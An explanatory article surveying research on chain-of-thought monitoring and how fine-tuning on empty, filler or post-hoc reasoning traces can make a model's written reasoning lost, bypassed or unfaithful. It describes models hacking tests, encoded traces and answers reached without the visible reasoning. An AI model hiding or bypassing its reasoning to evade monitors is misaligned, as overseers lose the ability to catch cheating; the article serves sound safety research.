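# What training on suppressed or stub reasoning does to chain-of-thought monitorability

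## What is chain-of-thought monitoring, and what does it depend on?

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing AI systems by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in text before replying, often at much greater length than the answer needs. That text is its chain of thought (CoT). Developers have a second program, usually another language model, read it and flag signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. The method doesn't require understanding what happens inside the network, but it does depend on the written reasoning being related to how the model reaches its answer. Training can weaken that connection, and it may do so when the example responses contain reasoning that is blank, meaningless or composed after the fact.

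### How a reasoning model responds, and how it learns to

Suppose a user asks a model what a group of six pays if tickets cost 40 euros each and the group gets a quarter off. This question is X. The model might write "Six tickets cost 240. A quarter of 240 is 60. That leaves 180," and then answer "180 euros." The working is a trace, Z, and the answer is the output, O. The output can also be an action, such as an edit to a program. The trace sits in a reasoning block, which only special markers (often a pair of "think" tags) separate from the rest of the response. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out, the model emits ordinary text throughout, and software sorts the part between the markers into its own channel.

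Two kinds of training shape what goes into that block. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example responses and adjust the model to make it more likely to reproduce them. SFT commonly trains the model on both the trace and the answer, as in *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses SFT to make traces more informative. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses the simplest version, where a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the trace gains only when it helps to produce correct answers.

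So RL of this kind doesn't constrain the wording of the trace, while SFT trains the model to copy the wording of its examples. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model's drift away from human language has a finite limit under SFT but not under RL. That limit depends on the examples, however, so if they contain rows of dots, SFT will keep the model's trace close to that.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. Overseers can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. The paper also asks developers to track how well this works, because it may be fragile. Monitoring is appealing partly because misbehaving models have often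 stated their intent openly in the trace, writing things like "Let's hack" before doing so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors given only actions and answers, and longer traces tended to make monitoring easier.

### Reliance, faithfulness and monitorability

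A trace can be good for oversight in one respect and bad in another, and the research literature separates at least three properties.

Causal reliance is how much the answer changes when someone removes or alters the trace. In the ticket example, a tester could change 240 to 280 and let the model continue. An answer of 210 would mean the model used the altered figure. If it still answers 180, it either corrected the error or didn't rely on the figure.

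Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose the prompt includes an answer key, and the model copies 180 from it but writes out the arithmetic anyway. The trace is unfaithful even though every line of it is true, because it doesn't show that the answer came from the key.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour by reading the trace. For example, a monitor can easily detect that a model used the answer key if the trace contains "the key gives 180, so the sum should come to that". Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. For one of the analysing models, the jury's verdicts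 matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas always voting "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claimed memory overflow that could not occur. Two human experts working from the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained the information needed to judge the analyses, but the jury failed to use it.

A reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor even if it is incomplete or partly false. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, illustrates this with an invented trace. Given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The model lies about where the numbers came from, but the trace is still strong evidence that it did not solve the original problem. In the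 actual experiment, METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. A detector that saw the problem and the response, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. METR had to prompt the models heavily to make them use the clues at all, which may have made their traces more open than usual.

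In the opposite case, the answer depends on a trace that a monitor cannot read. Sullivan and Koller found a mild form of this in small models they trained with RL on school mathematics. When they swapped in a trace of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama models, so the answer depended on the trace's content. Yet other language models were worse at guessing the answer from these traces than from those of SFT-trained models. In one trace, the model calculated the price of grooming a dog but called it the cost of the dog.

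A person can still follow that. There is weaker evidence that complete gibberish can help a model reach its answer. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported garbled traces in DeepSeek's R1 and other models, and found that accuracy dropped by 53% when he cut the reasoning off where it became illegible. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting provider and found no gibberish, with an average illegibility score of about 2.3 instead of 4.3. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results, though he still thinks models get some use from illegible reasoning.

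### Two routes from question to answer

When a model produces its answer, both the question and the trace are available to it. Information can therefore reach the answer along two routes. On one, the question shapes the trace and the trace shapes the answer (X to Z to O). On the other, the answer comes directly from the question (X to O), through computation inside the network that never appears as text. The probability of a given answer adds up over all the traces the model might write:

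P(O | X) = Σ_Z P(Z | X) × P(O | X, Z)

The last factor contains both X and Z, but the model need not use Z. If P(O | X, Z) stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace has no effect on O.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes possible causal relationships between the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer. In a "causal chain", the trace fully determines the answer. In a "common cause" arrangement, the prompt produces both the trace and the answer, with no link between the two. Language models generally have a "full connection", in which the prompt affects the answer both directly and through the trace. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses methods from causal statistics to estimate how much of the question's effect on the answer travels by each route. Experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 had already made a pure causal chain implausible.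 They compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, and, as the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the feature shifted the answers without appearing in the traces. Some of the prompt's influence had therefore reached the answers directly, and a monitor cannot see that influence by reading the trace.

A model generates text from left to right, so the trace precedes the answer whether or not the model used it to reach the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict a model's final answer from a partly finished trace. On MMLU, a test that mostly asks for recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the trace, long before a monitor could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the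 monitor improved at almost the same pace for DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the two sets of questions was smaller for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise find that answers tend to settle in one abrupt step well before the reasoning ends, and that stopping there shortens traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

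Probes show that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether it affects behaviour. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Before a model wrote any reasoning, they could sometimes decode from its activations whether it would call an external tool. When they shifted the activations along the direction that encoded this decision, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

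### Why hard tasks are different

The structure of language models gives reason to expect that they need the trace for some tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow cannot finish in one pass. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, later passes can take it in at the bottom layer and build on it. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the trace as working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to go through it. A large model can probably do the ticket sum in a single pass, but it cannot do a long proof that way.

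The experiments mostly agree. METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complicated for the model to decode without a trace, and found three where the model plausibly neither showed its decoding nor mentioned the clue. Models often didn't mention simple clues. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a trace and made the model continue. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The mathematics errors were of a different type from the others, so the full spread can't be attributed to difficulty alone. But when the types of error were identical, the rate still rose by 12 to 24 percentage points from MMLU to the harder set.

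How difficult a task is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was readable earlier in larger models than in smaller ones on the same questions, so a task that forces today's model to reason in writing may not force a later model to do so.

A trace can be necessary for reaching an answer and still leave out some of what shaped it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examined diagnosis cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace, which rules out the possibility that the trace only justified an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, but the traces almost never mentioned it. A model may need to write out its reading of the laboratory values and still use the patient's sex without mentioning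 it. Monitoring therefore depends on whether the behaviour being monitored needs written reasoning, which is a stricter condition than the task needing it, and some harmful actions may need very little.

Tokens can also improve a model's accuracy when their content is unrelated to the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on synthetic reasoning tasks and found that irrelevant filler text raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. A model that does worse without its trace may therefore have needed the extra computation the tokens allowed, rather than their content.

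### Stub reasoning and the harm it could do

SFT teaches a model to reproduce the reasoning block it sees, so the contents of that block in the training data matter. The ticket question can illustrate four kinds of training example. An empty trace leaves the block blank or missing, so the example runs straight from the question to "180 euros". A filler trace has no content relevant to the question, such as a line of dots or the working for a different problem. A templated trace follows a form or wording imposed from outside, such as "I will identify the quantities, apply the relevant rule and check the result", which would suit many other questions equally well. A post-hoc trace is a justification written by a person or model that already had the answer, 180. It can match an honest trace word for word, so inspecting the data will not always reveal it.

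Training on such examples could harm monitoring in three ways. The reasoning may be lost, meaning that the model stops writing it and the monitor has nothing to read. Accuracy should then also fall on tasks that need a trace, which could alert developers to the problem. The reasoning may be bypassed, meaning that the model still writes a plausible trace but reaches its answer without relying on it. This is probably the most dangerous outcome for an overseer, because the trace looks the same as before. Or the reasoning may move, for instance into the final answer or code comments, while the monitor still reads only the reasoning block. Giving the monitor more of the response to read would fix that, but wouldn't help with bypassed reasoning. Counting the words in the reasoning block would detect lost reasoning, but it would miss bypassed reasoning and make moved reasoning look lost.

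## How does empty or stub reasoning get into training, and what does the loss teach?

Blank and stub reasoning traces mostly enter training because developers have no reasoning to put in the block or want a model that can also answer quickly. Few developers intend to make the model's reasoning uninformative.

### Data with answers only

When a company adapts a reasoning model to its own work using past questions and its staff's answers, the data may contain no reasoning because nobody wrote it down. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) recreates this situation with 2,674 chemistry questions, each paired with a response that explains the answer and then states it, but has no reasoning block.

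Before training, a chat template (a short script that comes with the model) converts each record into the model's own format. The template can put an empty reasoning block before the answer or leave the block out, and the person preparing the data may never notice which. Of the four models that Twist and colleagues studied, Qwen3-8B gets an empty block by default, while Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B get none. One consequence appears in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), where Qwen3 models tuned to assign codes to German tumour diagnoses no longer reasoned before answering, even in thinking mode.

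Templates can also delete existing reasoning. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template strips the reasoning from every reply before the user's latest message. In everyday use this saves space, but in training it can leave a conversation of three reasoned replies with reasoning only in the last. The training library then determines whether the model learns from the stripped replies. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, XTuner also removes the earlier reasoning but computes the loss only on the last reply, so the stripped replies serve only as context. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a replacement template for training Qwen3 that includes the reasoning block in every reply. A reply that never had a trace would then get an empty block.

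### Models with two modes

Developers also use empty blocks on purpose, to build hybrid models that can either reason at length or answer at once. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets out such a recipe in detail. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages:

1. SFT on long reasoning traces.
2. RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning, which the team calls thinking mode fusion.
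4. RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including switching modes on request.

For the third stage, the Qwen3 team generated the reasoned responses with the model from the end of the second stage and kept the acceptable ones, so that the extra SFT would not damage what the model had learned from RL. The responses without reasoning cover coding, mathematics, translation, role-play and other tasks. Each keeps an empty reasoning block, which gives all responses the same format and lets a developer turn reasoning off by inserting the empty block. A flag in the user's message or the system message sets the mode. Some reasoned examples have no flag, which makes reasoning the default. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones.

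Other developers vary the proportions. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) used about 600,000 examples of each kind. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean and English model, reports a ratio of roughly 13 to 1 in favour of reasoning, counted in tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a less direct method, training specialist models with RL under different length penalties and then combining them into one model with a no-think mode and two levels of reasoning. Current models usually reason by default. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists reasoning as the default for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and as permanently on for Kimi K3.

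Sources differ somewhat on whether the same question should appear in both modes. A.X K2's training data paired every prompt with one response that included reasoning and one that didn't, so that the model would have to follow the mode instruction and could not guess the mode from the type of question. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that using different questions for the two modes made no-think responses shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are compatible, since the first concerns which mode the model picks and the second concerns the length of its no-think responses.

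The choice between reasoning and answering directly probably matters more for monitoring. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes methods that pair easy questions with empty reasoning blocks and hard ones with full traces, so that the model learns to choose when to reason. An overseer then can't know in advance which responses will contain reasoning.

### Traces that someone has selected or written backwards

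Even full-length reasoning traces reflect how developers filtered them. For the first stage of Qwen3's training, the team discarded questions that another model could answer without reasoning. That probably helps monitoring, since the remaining questions are ones where reasoning in the trace helps reach the answer. The team then took responses from an earlier reasoning model and dropped those with wrong answers, heavy repetition, mixed languages, or a trace that didn't match the final summary. It also dropped responses that were clearly guesses. This last filter removes bad reasoning, but also examples of a model admitting that it is guessing. I would expect a model trained this way to be a little less likely to admit a guess, though that is conjecture.

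An easy way to add reasoning to answer-only data is to have a model write a trace from each known answer. For one comparison, Twist and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each chemistry question with its correct answer and asked for a concise summary of the steps, starting with "Okay,". They got usable traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples and left the other 266 without one. A single training set can therefore contain both post-hoc traces with a fixed opening and examples with no reasoning.

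Stubs can also come from ordinary use. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a prompting technique that makes a model skip its reasoning by filling its reasoning block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." Anyone who trained on the resulting responses would be training on stub traces.

### The trace term and the answer term

SFT lowers a quantity called the loss. In the standard version, which Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also use, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example response. The response consists of a trace Z followed by an answer O, so its probability is P(Z | X) × P(O | X, Z), and the loss splits into two parts:

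loss = −log P(Z | X) − log P(O | X, Z)

We call the part with P(Z | X) the trace term and the part with P(O | X, Z) the answer term. Each is zero when the model gives the corresponding text probability 1, and grows as that probability falls. Z includes the markers that open and close the reasoning block. Some training set-ups also include the question in the loss, which adds −log P(X) but doesn't change the other terms.

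The predictions below are inferred from this formula, which describes what training rewards on the examples themselves. A network can generalise from those examples in more than one way, so the predictions need testing against experiments.

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?", with the answer 408. The table shows four versions of the training example.

| Trace | Contents of the reasoning block | What the trace term rewards | What the answer term rewards |
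|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | Writing out the working | Getting 408 from the question and the working |
| Empty | Nothing | Skipping the working | Getting 408 from the question alone |
| Filler | A row of dots | Writing dots | Getting 408 from the question, despite the dots |
| Post-hoc | The answer is 408, because 408 ÷ 24 = 17. | Stating 408 at once, then defending it | Copying 408 from the trace |

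Masking the loss over the reasoning block removes the trace term in every row. The answer term remains, and the model still conditions on the block's contents when it produces the answer.

### Empty traces: how skipping becomes the main lesson

Suppose, for illustration, that before fine-tuning a reasoning model has a 0.1% chance of leaving the block empty, and a 50% chance of answering 408 if it does. With natural logarithms, the trace term is 6.9 and the answer term is 0.7. About nine-tenths of the loss comes from the empty block, because the model would normally have reasoned.

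For a single token, the push on the model's score is proportional to 1 − P rather than to the loss. Here that gives 0.999 for the empty block (treated as one token) and 0.5 for the answer, so the push towards skipping is only about twice as strong at first. But every example pushes towards the same empty block, whereas the answers differ from one question to the next. Over three passes through the chemistry data, a model would see that block about 8,000 times. This is consistent with Twist and colleagues' finding that valid traces disappeared in several models.

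SFT may also be an unusually effective way to teach skipping. *Think or Not?* (2025) blanked out some traces during SFT so that RL could teach a vision-language model when to reason. When the researchers left out that SFT stage and only told the model it could skip reasoning on easy questions, it did so twice on one dataset and never on another. RL can only reinforce behavior a model already produces, and this model almost never skipped its reasoning.

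If a hybrid model already leaves the reasoning block empty 99% of the time when the prompt has a no-think flag, adding the flag to each training question cuts the trace term from 6.9 to 0.01. The model then has almost nothing left to learn about skipping reasoning. ms-swift's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a widely available training library, offers this as one way to fine-tune on answer-only data without losing the model's reasoning. Without the flag, the fine-tuning contradicts Qwen3's original training, in which a missing flag meant that the model should reason.

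The same guide recommends masking the empty block, an option Qwen's *ms swift* page also lists. In the invented example, masking leaves only the answer term of 0.7. The mask has to cover the closing marker, or the model would still learn to close the block immediately. Masking can't help if the template left the block out altogether, because the loss on the answer's first word then teaches the model to start answering where it would have opened a reasoning block.

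Masked text still affects what the model learns. *GLM-5* (2026), which used masking for a different purpose, kept mistakes in the training examples but masked them so that the model would learn to correct errors without learning to make them. The model learned from the text that followed the mistakes. When the masked text is an empty reasoning block, the text that follows is an answer with no reasoning before it, so training still strengthens the model's tendency to go directly from question to answer.

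### Could practice at direct answers weaken full traces?

The answer term in these examples trains P(O | X, Z) only for an empty Z. A monitor depends on what happens when the model writes a full trace. These examples can affect that case only indirectly, through the weights that compute P(O | X, Z) for both empty and full traces.

Calculus gives a first approximation. Let g(Z) be the gradient of log P(O | X, Z), meaning the direction in which to change the weights so that the answer after trace Z becomes more likely. After one small step of plain gradient descent on the answer term for an empty block, with step size η,

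change in log P(O | X, Z) ≈ η × g(Z) · g(empty)

If the two directions are unrelated, the dot product is close to zero and answers after a full trace don't change. If they are similar, 408 also becomes more likely after a full trace. That is harmless when the trace's working leads to 408. It would be a problem if 408 also became more likely after a trace that contains the error "17 × 4 = 78" and ends at 418, because the model's answer would then depend less on the trace's contents. The formula doesn't give the size of this effect.

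There is evidence that training a model in one mode affects the other. The Qwen team found that Qwen3 could answer from a reasoning trace cut off partway, although they never trained it to. In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025), training a hybrid model only on examples with reasoning improved its answers with reasoning turned off. On a mathematics test, Wang and colleagues' hybrid model scored 77% in no-think mode, while a model trained only to answer directly scored 53%. The hybrid's responses were about seven times longer, however, so much of its advantage may have come from reasoning within the answer. In the last two cases, training on reasoning affected direct answers. The concern for monitoring is that training on direct answers may also affect reasoning.

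Training a model to answer without reasoning also has limits. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no earlier instruction training, on 20,480 mathematics examples, and its score on the competition test AIME24 rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. When they removed the reasoning blocks from the same data and kept only the worked summaries and answers, the score reached only 17.0%. If a model can't learn to solve hard problems without a long trace, it can't easily learn to bypass that trace. I therefore expect any bypassing to appear first on easier questions.

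Training on empty traces can distort measurements of causal reliance because it directly raises the chance that the model answers 408 with no working. A test that deletes the trace would then find a smaller drop in accuracy, even if the model used its full traces exactly as before. A test that changes a number in the trace instead avoids this problem.

### Filler traces: practice at ignoring the text

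A row of dots contains no information about 17 × 24, so a model trained to produce 408 after the dots has to get the answer from the question, perhaps helped by the extra computation that Baherwani and colleagues found filler tokens can provide. But the model might learn only to ignore dots, which would do little harm to its ordinary traces.

A reasoning block about a different problem is a more serious test. Suppose the block correctly works out that 19 × 23 = 437, while the answer in the training example is still 408. A model that relies on its trace will tend to answer 437 and incur a large loss. Training then pushes it to answer from the question even when the trace contains fluent arithmetic that leads to a different answer, which is direct practice at bypassing the trace. The model could still reach an equally low loss in a benign way, such as by using the working only when its numbers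 match the question.

Templated traces can have a similar effect, even though they look more like real reasoning. A stock phrase with no figures helps the model reach the answer about as much as dots do. If the template has spaces for the actual figures and intermediate results, the model can use them, and the example is closer to a full trace.

Masking the loss on the reasoning tokens could make filler harder to detect. The model is no longer trained to write dots or irrelevant sums, so it may keep writing normal-looking traces, but the loss on the answer still trains it to ignore those traces.

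### Post-hoc traces: reliance without explanation

The loss depends only on an example's text, not on how it was written. If someone who already knows the answer writes the same three lines of arithmetic as the full trace, training on them has the same effect. A post-hoc trace can do harm only through changes that knowing the answer made to the text.

In the table's version, the trace states 408 before any calculation, so the trace term trains the model to produce 408 straight from the question, inside the reasoning block. The answer term is then easy to minimize, because the model can copy the number. If a tester changed 408 to 418 in the trace, the answer would probably change too, and the model would appear to rely heavily on its reasoning. Causal reliance has therefore gone up, but faithfulness has gone down because the trace doesn't show how the model found 408.

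Real examples are likely to be subtler. A writer who already knows the answer can leave out false starts, or introduce a useful number without saying where it came from. A model trained on many such traces could learn to present a tidy derivation whether it solved the problem or found the answer in a leaked key. Masking the trace from the loss would stop training the model to write such justifications, but would still train it to copy the answer from them.

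### Different traces, different harms

By this argument, training on empty traces mainly risks teaching the model to stop writing out its reasoning, and training on filler traces risks teaching it to reach answers without using what it writes. Training on post-hoc traces leaves reasoning that still influences the answer but explains less than it appears to.

Whether reasoning moves out of the block depends more on the answer that follows it. The chemistry responses contained explanations, and Ren and colleagues' stripped examples kept their step-by-step summaries. If the block is empty and the answer reads "17 × 24 is 340 plus 68, which makes 408," the model can use 340 and 68 to reach 408, just as it would in a trace. Training on such examples rewards working outside the block. If the answer is only "408", it has no text in which the model could write its working.

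The derivation also implies a testable prediction about remedies. Masking should help considerably to keep traces present after training on empty blocks, because it removes the loss term that rewards skipping them. It should help much less to keep the model relying on its trace after training on filler, because the pressure to ignore the trace comes from the answer term, which masking leaves in place.

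## How can one test whether reasoning produces the answer?

Many tests of causal reliance build on four edits to the trace that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried on a 175-billion-parameter chat model at Anthropic. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares reasoning across languages, still uses all four. For the earlier ticket question, whose answer is 180 euros, the edits look like this:

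| Edit | Text the model receives | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Six tickets cost 240. | Answers at once |
| Insert a mistake | Six tickets cost 280. | Continues the trace, then answers |
| Paraphrase | For six people, the full price is 240. | Continues the trace, then answers |
| Replace with filler | ... ... ... ... | Answers at once |

### What each edit shows

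Lanham and colleagues gave the model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and cut each reasoning trace short after each sentence in turn. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model could usually have given the same answer without the reasoning. The model's answers could also depend on reasoning that barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than in any other set except algebra.

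If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut short, the answer didn't depend on the missing text, but it may still have depended on the text before the cut. Scalena and colleagues found that, in one of OpenAI's open models, changing numbers did the most damage before the answer had settled. Later steps hardly mattered, even when the model appeared to be rechecking its work. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut the traces of eight models at late steps that looked like padding. The steps were padding on simple tasks, but on tasks with heavier computation the cut removed working that the model still needed.

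A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a model that is partly guessing will change its answer wherever the tester cuts the trace. When *CRoS* (2026) rewarded models for answers that changed under truncation, the models wrote shorter, less informative traces that often never derived the answer.

Inserting a mistake avoids some of this, since the trace keeps its length and most of its content. If the answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring the trace. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the inserted mistake led to 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and the model picked 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because current reasoning models often correct inserted mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), models often recovered from disruptions to their traces, but inserted random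 text commonly lengthened the remaining reasoning by more than 50%, and false statements also lengthened it substantially. Testers should therefore check the reasoning that follows the mistake as well as the answer, because extra reasoning suggests that the model read the mistake.

Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a trace carries hidden information. Lanham and colleagues had a second model, which could not see the question, reword the start of each trace. Accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against a hidden code. But a model whose answers don't depend on its trace would also pass this test, so the result is informative only when another test shows that the answers do depend on it. Rewording can also change how much a model reasons. In the robustness study, it shortened most models' reasoning by about 60%, apparently because the reworded text expressed less doubt and the models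 stopped early.

The filler edit tests whether extra tokens help regardless of content. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the trace with dots did not improve their model's accuracy, so its benefit from reasoning did not come from the additional computation alone. This result can't be assumed to hold for other models, because Baherwani and colleagues found gains of up to 13 points from irrelevant text in newer ones.

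Editing one step at a time can also make a long trace look less important than it is. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted, blanked out or paraphrased single steps and found that all three edits led to very similar outcomes. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the remaining steps.

Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to learn how their model reached its answers. They could rule out particular explanations, but they couldn't check whether their tests gave the right result.

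### Three scores, and a problem with the formula

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) turned three edits into numerical scores. The scores use the probability that a model gives to its own answer, so they can detect a weaker link between reasoning and answer before any answer changes.

The first score, Necessity, tests whether the model needs a trace at all. Let p be the probability of the answer after the model's own trace, and p₀ the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason. Then

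Necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

The score is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and approaches 1 as p₀ approaches zero. It can mislead in between, as three invented cases show:

| Probability with the trace | Probability without it | Drop, in percentage points | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.54 |

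In the second case the trace hardly matters, because the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without it. Yet its score is close to the first case's and well above the third's, because the formula depends only on the ratio between log p₀ and log p. When p is close to 1, log p is close to zero, and even a small drop in probability makes the ratio large.

Fine-tuning can therefore change the necessity score without changing how much the model depends on its reasoning trace. Suppose p₀ stays at 0.50 while training makes the model more confident after reasoning, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99. The necessity score then rises from 0.74 to 0.97. Comparisons of models before and after training should report both probabilities alongside the score.

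Substantivity uses the same formula, but replaces p₀ with the probability of the answer after an equally long trace from an unrelated task. A value near zero suggests that any text of that length would have made the answer about as likely. Paraphrasability compares the original trace with a reworded one and reverses the sign, so it is near zero when the wording doesn't matter and negative when it does. Together, the scores can distinguish faults that look alike. For example, high Necessity with Substantivity near zero would suggest that the answer depends on the presence of the tokens but not on their content.

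### Trying the scores on models with known faults

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues built model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular fault. They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The three tasks had 5,000 training examples each. One asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, another requires counting business days and calculating dates, and the third asks for the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. A different model, Qwen3-4B, got 15% to 18% of these questions right without a reasoning trace and at least 92.5% with one, so the tasks seem to require written reasoning, at least for small models.

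For each task, the researchers trained four variants:

- The healthy variant learned from correct traces that a larger model had checked.
- The encoded variant learned from the same traces after a fixed codebook had replaced numbers and key terms. In the grid task, "1" became "minnow" and "island" became "reef".
- The filler variant learned from traces that solved a problem from a different task, followed by the right answer to the original question.
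- The post-hoc variant learned from the healthy traces, but its prompts supplied the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it.

Liu and colleagues measured all three scores before training and at four points during a single pass through the data. Relative to the healthy variant, each score fell in the variant with the fault it was meant to detect: Necessity in the post-hoc variant, Substantivity in the filler variant, and Paraphrasability in the encoded variant.

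The signals didn't all appear at the same time. On the grid task, the drop in Paraphrasability was clearest early and then faded. The filler and encoded variants were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may have distorted some scores. That difficulty fits the earlier expectation that a model can't easily learn to bypass a trace it needs.

The experiment is less informative about how such training affects a model in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues prompted the faulty variants to misbehave during testing as well as training. In the test prompts, they told the filler variant to reason about an unrelated task and gave the post-hoc variant the correct answer. They left that answer in the prompt even when they removed the trace to measure Necessity, so almost any competent model would repeat it without reasoning, with or without the training.

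The filler result has a similar weakness. The variant's own traces were already about another task, so swapping in a different irrelevant trace removed little relevant content. A person reading the traces would have seen at once that they were off topic. A model that writes a relevant trace and ignores it would be more worrying, but this experiment did not produce one.

The scores shifted during training, so training had some effect under these prompts. Testing whether the effect persists would require giving the trained variants a plain question and the untrained model the special prompts. Without those comparisons, the study mainly shows that the scores can detect certain faults.

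### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Reliance tests leave open whether someone reading the trace would notice misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, measure this by giving a model's output to a monitor and checking its verdicts. Their score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of cases with the behaviour and clears 95% of the rest scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that decides by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

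Guan and colleagues chose this score because more common measures, such as accuracy, change with how often the behaviour occurs. Fine-tuning may well change how often a model cheats, which could raise or lower accuracy even if the monitor recognised cheating just as well as before.

To calculate the rates, a tester has to know what the model actually did. Guan and colleagues therefore give models coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. They also use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution paths, and check whether the monitor can find one of those paths in the trace of a correct answer. In other evaluations, they change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model.

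The hint evaluations have to allow for a model giving the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of those answers, and scale the mark down if it flags fewer.

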